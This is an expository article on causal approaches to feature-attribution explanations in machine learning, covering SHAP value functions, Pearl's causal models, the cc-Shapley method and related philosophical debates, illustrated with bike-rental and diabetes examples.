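# Adding causal information to feature-attribution explanations

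## What a feature attribution tells its reader and what it leaves out

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, called features, into an output. For example, it might turn a patient's symptoms into a probability of flu, or the date and the weather into a forecast of bicycle hires. The most accurate models often combine their inputs in so many steps that even their developers cannot follow how they produced a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such outputs understandable, and feature attribution is one of its most common tools. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. Most attributions are post-hoc explanations, which an analyst computes after the model has been trained and without changing it. The person who receives the explanation, called the explainee, usually sees a bar chart with one bar per feature.

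A feature attribution shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but not why it mattered, how the features depend on one another, or what would happen if one were changed. Researchers have tried to answer these causal questions by combining attributions with explicit causal models.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. If a model classes a patient as having flu, the weights might show sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

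Even a bare list of weights can be useful. "Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's weights for one post showed that the classification depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who sees these weights has good reason to discount the 94% accuracy.

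### The Shapley value

Shapley values have a more exact definition. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought them into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP.

Suppose that the explainee starts with no information about the case. The sensible guess is then the model's average prediction, which serves as the baseline. Now reveal the features one at a time. With each one the expected prediction moves, and the feature just revealed gets the credit or the blame for the move. Once the last feature is out, the expected prediction has arrived at the actual one. Since the size of a move can depend on what the explainee knew before it, the Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

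$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is a set of features that come before feature $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the explainee knows only the features in $S$. The bracketed term is therefore the change in expected output when the explainee also learns feature $i$, and the fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ precede $i$.

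In every order the moves run without a gap from the baseline to the prediction, so their averages do too. With $\phi_0$ for the baseline,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

or in words, the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy this rule together with two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that leaves the feature's contribution as large as before or makes it larger.

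The theorem determines the scores only once someone has chosen a value function, and there is more than one way to choose it. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill the gaps. Marginal Shapley values fill them with values from the data at large, as if the unknown features were independent of the known ones, while conditional Shapley values fill them with values that are typical given the known features. Lundberg and Lee define their scores conditionally and then assume independence to simplify the computation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. Their survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was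 below 0.5. Two competent analysts can therefore give a reader quite different rankings of the same features.

### Bike rentals on a cool day in a warm season

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses season and temperature, which are plainly not independent, to show the problem with the independence assumption. The numbers in the following version of its example are invented.

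Let $X_1$ be the season, coded as a number that is high in the warm part of the year and low in the cold part, and let $X_2$ be the temperature. Both are on a standardised scale, so that 0 is the yearly average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Season affects temperature by the rule

$$X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + \text{noise}$$

where the noise, with mean 0, stands for everything else that makes one day warmer than another at the same time of year. A model predicts how many rentals above the daily average there will be, with the formula $f = 100\,X_2$. Season was available to the model as an input, but it ended up with a weight of zero.

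On the day in question $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, so the model predicts 50 rentals more than average. The baseline is 0, because the average temperature is 0. For marginal Shapley values the analyst needs four values of $v$. With nothing known, $v = 0$. With only the season known, $v$ is still 0, because the temperature comes from the data at large and averages 0 whatever the season. With only the temperature known, $v = 50$, and with both known, $v = 50$ again. Two features allow two orders:

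| Order of revealing | Season's contribution | Temperature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Season, then temperature | 0 − 0 = 0 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Temperature, then season | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Average | 0 | +50 |

For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's value minus its mean. This gives the same result, with 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 for season and 100 × (0.5 − 0) = 50 for temperature.

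### What the explainee still does not know

"Season 0, temperature +50" describes the formula exactly, but it doesn't tell the explainee why temperature matters, whether because people like to ride in mild weather or because of some accident in the data. The scores also don't show that season drives temperature. An explainee who sees the zero may conclude that the time of year is irrelevant to the forecast, although a typical day at $x_1 = 1$ has a temperature of 0.8 and a forecast of 80. Nor can the explainee see that this day is cold for its season, since its temperature of 0.5 is above the yearly average but 0.3 below what is expected for the season. The scores also don't show how a change would affect the forecast, for instance whether the same weather pattern at another time of year would have produced the same one.

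Leaving out the comparison with the season can reverse the sign of temperature's effect. Temperature raises the forecast by 50 relative to the average day of the year, but lowers it by 30 relative to an ordinary day at that time of year. A manager who wonders why the forecast is so low for a summer day therefore gets a chart showing that temperature increased the predicted number of rentals.

Something similar happens with real data. Heskes and colleagues trained a model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012 and compared its predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13 °C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, which is low for October and high for December. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Causal Shapley values, which account for the effect of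 season on temperature, gave different explanations for the two days. Heskes and colleagues chose this pair of days as an illustration, so it shows that the problem occurs but gives little indication of how often.

Even a careful reader could not infer the causal structure from the scores in this case. Heskes and colleagues compared four causal structures for two features: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, a hidden third factor drives both, or each influences the other. They kept the observable data distribution and the model's formula the same, and the marginal values were identical in all four.

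This supports an argument in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), which reviews types of explanation to select some for a software agent in a simulated medical triage task. Attributions show which features influenced a decision, including those that favored a different one. People can take them in quickly from a graph or highlighted text, studies have found that they make a system more predictable to its users, and they can help a human team member spot biases in the system. However, different users interpret the same attribution differently. Attributions can also be unreliable, misleading or open to deliberate manipulation, and so encourage unwarranted trust. Even a sound attribution shows which feature was important without explaining why. The paper cites earlier work for this last point and does not test it, but the bike example makes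 it hard to dispute.

How much the omission matters depends on what people want from an explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why one event happened instead of another they had expected, and they want a cause that explains the difference. They also want only some of the causes. Asked why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, people prefer "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", since there is oxygen at every launch and most shuttles have sound seals. Statistical facts satisfy them poorly unless accompanied by a cause. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be content to hear that most of the class got about 50%.

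On this account, the manager's question is probably "why 50, when I expected 80?", and a good answer would be that the day is unusually cold for the season. That answer gives a single abnormal cause, selected to explain the difference from the 80 the manager expected. Van der Waa and others have developed methods that answer such contrastive questions directly. The marginal scores instead use a fixed comparison, to the average over the whole year, which the explainee cannot change.

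Miller's evidence comes largely from everyday events, short stories and human conduct, so applying it to the outputs of statistical models is an argument by analogy. Some of his evidence also suggests that giving only one or two causes is not a safe rule for every purpose. He describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a song recommender, in which complete explanations helped people understand the system, and people liked correct but incomplete explanations least. Yet Miller also argues that extracting a causal chain and showing it to someone is causal attribution and not yet explanation, because most lay people cannot be expected to interpret the chain. Causal information may be necessary for a good answer to a why-question, but he gives no reason to think it is sufficient.

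### The language of causal models

Supplying the missing information requires a notation that distinguishes "season affects temperature" from "season and temperature go together". Ordinary algebra does not, since $X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + \text{noise}$ can be rearranged to put season ($X_1$) on the left. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the notation that most of this research uses. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) remarks that a few decades ago scientists had no way to write an equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

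His solution is the structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term. The equations now run in one direction only. In the bike example, season depends on nothing else in the model, temperature depends on season and noise, and the prediction depends on temperature alone. The causal graph is the drawing of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

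season → temperature → prediction

The missing arrows are as informative as the ones shown. There is no arrow from temperature to season, because a warm spell in January does not change the season. Season also has no arrow directly to the prediction, because it has no weight in the formula.

An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, which removes the arrows pointing into it in the graph. If someone *observes* a temperature of 0.5, the best linear guess for the season rises from 0 to 0.4. If someone could *set* the temperature to 0.5 with enormous heaters, the guess would stay at 0, because heating the air does not change the season. An intervention on the season does affect the temperature, since the arrow points that way. Under $do(X_1 = 1)$, the average temperature goes to 0.8 and the average prediction to 80. Nobody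 can carry out that intervention, but it is still a well-defined way to ask how much the season contributes.

Season affects the prediction only through temperature. A feature's direct effect is the part that does not pass through other features, and its indirect effect is the part that does. Season has a direct effect of 0, because setting $x_1 = 1$ in the model while temperature keeps its usual distribution does not change the average output. Its indirect effect is 80. Temperature has a direct effect of 50 and no indirect effect, because it does not influence any other feature. Heskes and colleagues observe that marginal Shapley values can, by construction, represent only direct effects, which is why season scored 0. Simply adding the indirect effect to the chart would not work, because the totals of 80 and 50 do not sum to the prediction of 50. The two features need some rule for sharing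 the credit.

Graphs also help readers avoid mistaking a selection effect for a real relationship. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Conditioning on a collider, which means looking only at cases where it has a certain value, can make its independent causes appear related. Suppose that warm weather and public holidays both increase the number of bikes that people actually hire, and that holidays are equally likely to fall on warm and cold days. The number of hires is then a collider. Among the busiest days, the cold ones will tend to be holidays, because a cold day is less likely to be that busy without one. An analyst who studied only busy days would see this association and could wrongly conclude that holidays make the weather colder.

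### Observing, intervening, imagining otherwise

Pearl arranges causal questions in three levels and argues that one cannot answer a question at a higher level using only information from a lower one. The lowest level is observing, with expressions such as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that one has seen $x$. For example, rental records alone are enough to work out that the average forecast is 0 on days when the season is 0.

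The second level is intervening, and its typical expression is $P(y \mid do(x))$. An example is asking what would happen to rentals if the company doubled its price. Pearl argues that past sales at high prices are a poor guide, because the circumstances that led to those prices may differ from those of a decision to raise them now. Answering the question requires an experiment or a causal model.

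At the third level, imagining otherwise, the analyst starts from what actually happened and works out what would have happened had something been different. On the day with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the season contributes 0.8 to the temperature, so the noise must have been −0.3. To find what the forecast would have been that day in an average season, the analyst keeps this noise and sets the season to 0, which gives a temperature of −0.3 and a forecast of −30. Setting the season to 0 across all days gives an average forecast of 0 instead. The two answers differ because the counterfactual is about this particular day, which was cold for its season. The calculation requires the equation, with its coefficient of 0.8 and its additive noise, because the graph alone does not give a number. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a similar general rule, that each step up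 requires stronger assumptions or better data and yields richer information.

*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) takes up the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that Pearl's separation of interventions from counterfactuals lacks a justification, and supports it with formal results that make the boundary less clear. The dispute does not affect the distinction between observation and the two higher levels, which matters most for attributions. Miller places why-questions at the top level, while Sarpong and Commey place most attribution methods at the bottom because their scores are associational and become causal only under assumptions about the origin of the data that authors rarely state. Marginal Shapley values are a borderline case. Computing them involves setting some of the model's inputs by hand, which is a kind of intervention, but it affects only the formula's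 output, not the actual weather.

### The prediction and the outcome

The prediction $f$ and the outcome it predicts, the number of bikes people hire, also have different causes. Longer daylight and tourists may well increase summer rentals whatever the temperature, so season can directly affect actual rentals even though its direct effect on this model's forecast is 0. Conversely, an employee who types 0.8 instead of 0.5 into the temperature field raises the forecast from 50 to 80 without changing how many bikes people hire.

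It is easy to confuse a feature's effect on the model's output with its effect on the outcome being predicted. Heskes and colleagues define their scores through expected values of the model's output, but in their discussion they describe each score as an estimate of the feature's total effect "on the target". The two effects coincide only if the model has captured how the outcome comes about, which good predictive accuracy does not guarantee. The newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate, yet adding the word "Posting" to a message would push its output towards "Atheism" without changing the writer's beliefs.

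## Choosing the causal question the explanation must answer

A prediction and the outcome it predicts have different causes, so an analyst has to decide which of the two to explain before computing an attribution. An analyst explaining the prediction can ask how the model used its input values or how the facts behind those values caused one another.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will default on a loan. A developer checking the model wants to know how it used its inputs. A rejected applicant may want to know how the facts of her case led to the refusal. If she lost her job and then used up her savings, the job loss matters to her question even if the model uses only savings. An economist studying defaults may want to know what income and savings indicate about whether people repay, regardless of this particular model. Each question has its own value function. In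 the table, $Y$ is the real outcome and $\bar S$ is the set of features not in $S$.

| Question | Value function $v(S)$ | Who typically asks |
|---|---|---|
| How did the model use its inputs? | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Developer |
| How did the facts of the case lead, through one another, to the prediction? | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, with a causal graph of the facts | Person decided about |
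| What do the features indicate about the real outcome? | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Scientist |

In the bike example, with only the season known, the first two value functions give 0 and 80. The third depends on how many bikes people actually hire in that season, which you can't work out from the model's formula.

The roles in the last column are only typical. An applicant who suspects that the bank held her postcode against her is asking how the model used its inputs, just as a developer would. In a dissertation on what explainable AI explains, Freiesleben similarly distinguishes associative from causal explanations, and explanations of the model from explanations of the phenomenon being modelled.

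Conditional Shapley values, which use $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, are not in the table, but they come closest to answering the scientist's question. If the model is the best possible predictor of $Y$ from all the features, its expected output given some of the features equals the expected value of $Y$ given those features. With a poorer model, conditional values show only what the known features indicate about the model's output.

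### Typing in a number or changing a fact

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defended marginal averaging on causal grounds. Other researchers had tried to improve SHAP by replacing Lundberg and Lee's marginal shortcut with more accurate estimates of the conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues argued that the shortcut was the right method and that replacing it was a mistake.

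Their argument separates a true feature, such as the temperature outdoors, from the corresponding input, which is the number in the model's temperature field. The two are normally equal, but typing a different number into the field changes neither the weather nor the number in the season field. An intervention on some inputs therefore leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

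The intervention here acts on the inputs, not on the facts, and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. To compute it, the analyst needs to know only that the inputs determine the output, and doesn't need a causal graph of seasons and temperatures. The analyst draws the unknown inputs together from the same real cases, which preserves their dependence on one another.

Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, follow this view and use marginal averaging by default, according to the 2026 paper *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*.

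Critics object that marginal averaging tests the model on impossible cases. If the known season is midwinter and the analyst draws the temperature from the whole year, some combinations will be heatwaves in January. The training data contain no such days, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) rejects marginal averaging for this reason. (The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that really occur.) The paper offers two replacements, one that learns to fill in the unknown features realistically and one that learns the value function directly.

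*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels pictures with many black pixels "dog". If the analyst hides pixels by turning them black, the explanation for a picture of a dog will partly reflect this quirk. The same paper describes how Slack and colleagues manipulated explanations by training a model that differed from the original only on unrealistic inputs. Someone could use this method to conceal how a model treats real applicants.

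The objection is weak against a linear model, which applies the same formula to possible and impossible cases, but much stronger against a flexible model. The marginal score still describes the function $f$ correctly over all the inputs it could receive, but an explainee who cares only about real cases may learn little from it. Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that keeps the intervention on the inputs but fills in the unknown ones only with realistic combinations.

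Realism may also conflict with ease of understanding. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) included a variant that draws every unknown feature separately, which breaks even the links among the unknown features and produces more impossible cases. The analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest.

Another objection, from *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), is that marginal averaging ignores root causes because it leaves out indirect effects. This is correct, but it does not show that Janzing and colleagues made an error. They explicitly set out to explain the system that turns inputs into an output and to remain neutral about causes in the outside world. The applicant who lost her job is asking about those outside causes.

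Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and they tested this on two applications. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

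The result shows that marginal values describe the model accurately, but the test favours them by design because it sets one input to its average and holds the others fixed, which is the same kind of change that marginal values measure. A real applicant who raised her income would probably change her savings too, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what she should do.

For the second application, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they assigned some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. This makes them more useful to a scientist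 looking for genes to test. However, part of the difference came from using a lasso. An elastic net, a linear model that biologists use more often for this task, already spreads its weights over correlated genes.

Not everyone accepts this division of labour. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concluded that Shapley values solve a game-theoretic problem that does not match the purposes people use them for, and advised against them outside narrow settings with a clear interpretation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of value function as controversial, and computes both kinds of score in its audit of models trained on US census data. Sarpong and Commey endorse the more modest rule that every paper should name the value function it uses.

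### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The sharpest disagreement is over features that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues use the formula $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two features that are always equal, both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is ½. Under conditional averaging, learning either feature reveals the other, so the first one learned receives the whole ½ and the second receives nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets ¼, although the formula does not contain $x_2$. Marginal averaging gives ½ to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

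This is consistent with the rule that a missing feature scores zero, because the rule applies to the value function $v$, not to the model $f$. The expected prediction changes when the explainee learns $x_2$, even though the model never uses it.

Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. Their model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict death within five years. BMI's marginal value was zero, while conditional values gave it credit and reduced the scores of the other features. They think this could help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even after developers have removed the feature. They add that simpler correlation checks could also find such substitutes.

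The bike example shows when the credit is justified. The original model has the formula $100\,X_2$ and never reads the season. Suppose that a second model has the formula $100\,X_1$ and never reads the temperature. On the same day, with season 1 and temperature 0.5, the unread features receive these Shapley values:

| Unread feature | Marginal | Intervening on the facts | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
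| Season, when the model reads only temperature | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Temperature, when the model reads only season | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If season comes first, it raises the original model's expected forecast from 0 to 80, and if it comes second it changes nothing, so its average is 40. Observing the season and setting it give the same result, because season causes temperature. In the second model, however, observing the temperature and setting it give different results. *Observing* a temperature of 0.5 raises the best guess for the season to 0.4 and the expected forecast to 40, so temperature's average over the two orders is 20. *Setting* the temperature doesn't change the season, so its average is 0.

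Janzing and colleagues are therefore right that an unread feature must score zero if the question is how the model used its inputs. If the question is how the facts led to the prediction, an unread feature deserves credit when it influences a feature the model reads, but not when it is only an effect of one. Conditional values do not distinguish these two cases, a fault that *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* calls causal reversion. They suit a question about information, where a symptom can be as useful as a cause. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function.

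### The breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Questions about the real outcome have a further difficulty, which Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate with a blood test. A doctor measures a patient's glucose, $G$, to find out whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$). Against instructions, the patient has eaten a breakfast with $C$ grams of carbohydrates. The reading follows the rule

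$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. Breakfasts contain 60 g on average, with a standard deviation of 25 g, and have nothing to do with who has the disease.

Consider two patients who both have a reading of 125. One ate 20 g, so the doctor would expect about 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. The reading is 32 above the first number and only 8 below the second, which points strongly to diabetes. The other patient ate 60 g, and the expected readings are 109 and 149. Now 125 is closer to the reading without diabetes, which is also the more common condition. Combining the distances with the 15% base rate by Bayes' rule gives

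$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probability of diabetes is about 96% for the patient who ate 20 g and about 3% for the one who ate 60 g.

These probabilities are correct, and a doctor should use them, but the Shapley values computed from them are easy to misread. Before the glucose reading is known, the explainee learns nothing about diabetes from the breakfast, so it contributes 0. The reading of 125 alone gives a probability of about 7%. Adding the 20 g breakfast then raises this to 96%, while the 60 g breakfast lowers it to 3%. Averaging over the two orders gives the small breakfast a score of about +44 percentage points and the larger one about −2. Over many patients, high carbohydrate intake goes with negative scores, which could be misread as showing that a big breakfast protects people from diabetes.

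The causal graph explains the pattern:

breakfast → glucose ← diabetes

Glucose is a collider. Among patients with the same reading, a larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose, so diabetes is less likely. Statisticians call a feature such as breakfast a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe define the term more broadly, as any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider.

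The answers to the three questions can differ greatly, as they do for the patient who ate 20 g. If a clerk types 60 instead of 20 into the breakfast field and leaves the glucose at 125, the model's output falls from 96% to 3%. If the patient had actually eaten 60 g, the glucose reading would have been 141 and the output would have stayed at 96%, because the model subtracts exactly what the extra food adds to the reading. The patient's actual condition would have been the same in both cases.

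*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions under which changing one input while holding the others fixed reveals a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, the independences in the data must match the causal graph, every relevant variable must be observed, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome. Glucose is an effect of diabetes, so the last condition fails here. Cheng and colleagues point out that experts usually know which features come after the outcome, even when they cannot draw the full graph. For example, a biologist may know that gene activity precedes the production of a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

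The condition also limits what we can conclude from the gene experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their simulated drug response was a sum of gene activities, so no gene could be an effect of the response. Conditional values did well there, but that result may not hold for medical tests, where the features are often symptoms of the disease.

### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the feature being scored differently from the features that form its context. The analyst observes the scored feature but sets the context by intervention. Their causal-context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley value, is

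$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr)$$

where $do(S)$ is short for setting the features in $S$ to their values. The weights are the same as in the ordinary Shapley value. Only the bracket has changed.

Breakfast has two contexts. With no context, the carbohydrates carry no information about diabetes, so the bracket is 0. With glucose as the context, the analyst sets the reading to 125 from outside, which removes both arrows into it. Breakfast and diabetes are then unconnected, and the probability of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate, so the bracket is again 0, as is the average. Martin and Haufe prove that the same holds for any feature with no open path to the outcome in the causal graph, because an intervention never opens a closed path.

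Glucose still scores about +36 points for the patient who ate 20 g, as it did under the ordinary method. This is because no arrow points into breakfast, which makes setting the breakfast equivalent to observing it. The ordinary scores of 44 and 36 add up to the full difference between the 15% baseline and the prediction, apart from rounding, but the cc-Shapley scores of 0 and 36 cover less than half of it. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their scores need not add up, which they see as a drawback of treating the scored feature and its context differently. A bar chart of cc-Shapley values therefore cannot show how a prediction was built up from the baseline.

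Intervening on the scored feature as well would not help, because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes. Both would score 0, as happens with do-Shapley, an earlier method by Jung and colleagues, and the test would appear useless. Causal Shapley values, which trace effects on the model's output, gave breakfast a negative score again. Martin and Haufe call that score false. They are right if the score is read as a statement about diabetes, but the model does lower its output when the breakfast figure rises and the glucose figure stays the same.

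Scoring each feature alone, with no context, would be simpler and would give breakfast its zero without a causal graph, but it would miss features that are informative only together. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on only when the switches are in the same position. If both positions are random, knowing one doesn't help predict the light, so each switch scored alone gets 0, even though the two positions together determine whether the light is on.

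The state of the light can be written as the product of two variables that are each −1 or +1. The argument holds with this coding but not with the 0 and 1 that Martin and Haufe use, because learning that one of their variables is 1 raises the expected product from ¼ to ½. Ordinary Shapley values and cc-Shapley values both divide the credit equally between the switches, since neither switch is a collider.

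### How well cc-Shapley works

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. In each model they measured how the importance of one feature changed when they added a second feature as context. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually moved the importance far from its original value, while setting it by intervention left the importance unchanged. They inferred the causal graphs from the data with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, rather than giving the method the true graphs. The simulated data suited this algorithm, which is designed for linear relations with noise that does not follow a normal distribution.

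A more complicated diabetes simulation used fasting glucose, long-term average blood sugar and BMI. High BMI raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave BMI a negative score. The collider effect was again the reason, since BMI and diabetes both raise the two blood measurements. With cc-Shapley, the score became positive.

The only real data came from a study of proteins in cells by Sachs and colleagues, for which biologists have an accepted causal graph. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Taken alone, PKC had a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the theory, but nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins. In this comparison, cc-Shapley stayed closer than ordinary Shapley to the one-at-a-time scores, but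 the light-switch example shows that those scores are an imperfect standard.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the analyst must fit two models for every combination of a feature and a context, and the number of contexts doubles with each added feature. It requires a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes. It does not apply directly to images, because the same pixel represents different things in different images.

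### Whether a model has causes at all

Bjøru's thesis, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, divides causal explanation methods into two groups. Internally causal methods measure the direct effect of the model's inputs on its output. Externally causal methods measure the indirect effect of real-world concepts on the output and explain it in terms of those concepts. Marginal Shapley values are internally causal in this sense, and an explanation that traces a refused loan to a lost job is externally causal. Both groups explain the model's output, so cc-Shapley, which explains the outcome, fits neither.

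In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman objects that nothing inside a model is strictly a cause. On his view, a trained model is a mathematical function, and the software that carries it out is an abstract specification. A computer running that software does contain causal processes, but the model is not any one computer. When a bug or hardware failure produces a wrong output, people say that the machine got the model's answer wrong, which would make no sense if the model and the machine were the same thing. If Buijsman is right, a temperature input does not literally cause a forecast, any more than the 2 causes the 4 in 2 + 2 = 4.

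The output still depends on the input, in that a different input would have given a different output, so Buijsman does not conclude that attributions are worthless. The philosopher James Woodward sets conditions for an intervention, such as that the change must affect the result only through the variable being changed. Buijsman finds that changes to a model's input satisfy all of these conditions once the word "cause" is removed from them. An analyst can therefore still use structural equations and interventions to explain a model.

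The formula $f = 100\,X_2$ does not give the explanation a direction. It determines the forecast from the temperature and equally the temperature from the forecast, but nobody would explain the temperature by the forecast. Baron and colleagues, writing about explanation in mathematics, suggested that the reverse dependence is usually indeterminate because many inputs can give the same output. Buijsman replies that some explanation tools compute a single closest input for any desired output, which removes the indeterminacy. He instead bases the direction on the order of execution, because every computer that runs the program has to process the input before it produces the output.

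Defenders of a Pearl-style account can answer that this concedes most of what they need. People who want an explanation usually ask about a particular event, such as a bank computer's refusal on a certain day. That event had physical causes, and the number in the savings field was one of them. Defenders can also say that, on Woodward's account, a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect while other factors stay fixed, and an input passes that test. This answer is weaker, because mathematical facts can depend on one another without causation, so dependence alone is not enough. The first answer avoids this problem because it appeals to a particular run on a particular machine.

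The dispute makes no difference to the scores as long as the computer works properly. It matters when the computer has a fault, because an attribution computed from the abstract formula would misdescribe what the computer did. The dispute also doesn't affect questions about things in the outside world, such as seasons, breakfasts and diabetes, because these are not mathematical objects.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, takes the opposite view to Buijsman, claiming that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He argues that a correct answer exists, namely the causal model of whatever system the explainee is asking about, and that the field has conflicting methods and failed tests because it neglects this answer. He sorts explanations into those about the data, the model and individual decisions, and links them to Pearl's levels of observing, intervening and imagining alternatives. He argues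 that the true structural causal model is necessary and sufficient for complete explanations of all three kinds.

The proof of sufficiency shows less than it appears to, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees exactly with the true causal model, so anyone who has that model has the answers almost by definition. The claim of necessity is more or less demanding depending on which system the question is about. If a developer asks how a model used its inputs, the relevant causal model is the program itself, which the developer already has and can run on any input. Janzing and colleagues needed no knowledge of the outside world to answer that question. The program is not enough for the applicant who lost her job, because it does not include the effect of employment on savings.

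## Obtaining a causal model of the features

Knowledge of causal links, such as the one from the applicant's lost job to her savings, can come from subject experts, data, or both.

### Asking experts

The most demanding option is to ask experts for the full causal graph. For every pair of features, they have to decide whether one directly causes the other and, if so, which is the cause. Seven features make 21 pairs, and 31 features make 465. Leaving out an arrow is as strong a claim as drawing one. The experts also have to be confident that no hidden variable affects more than one feature.

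If the causal graph is correct, an analyst can combine it with observational data to estimate the average result of any intervention on the features. To work out what would have happened in one case, the analyst also needs the structural functions.

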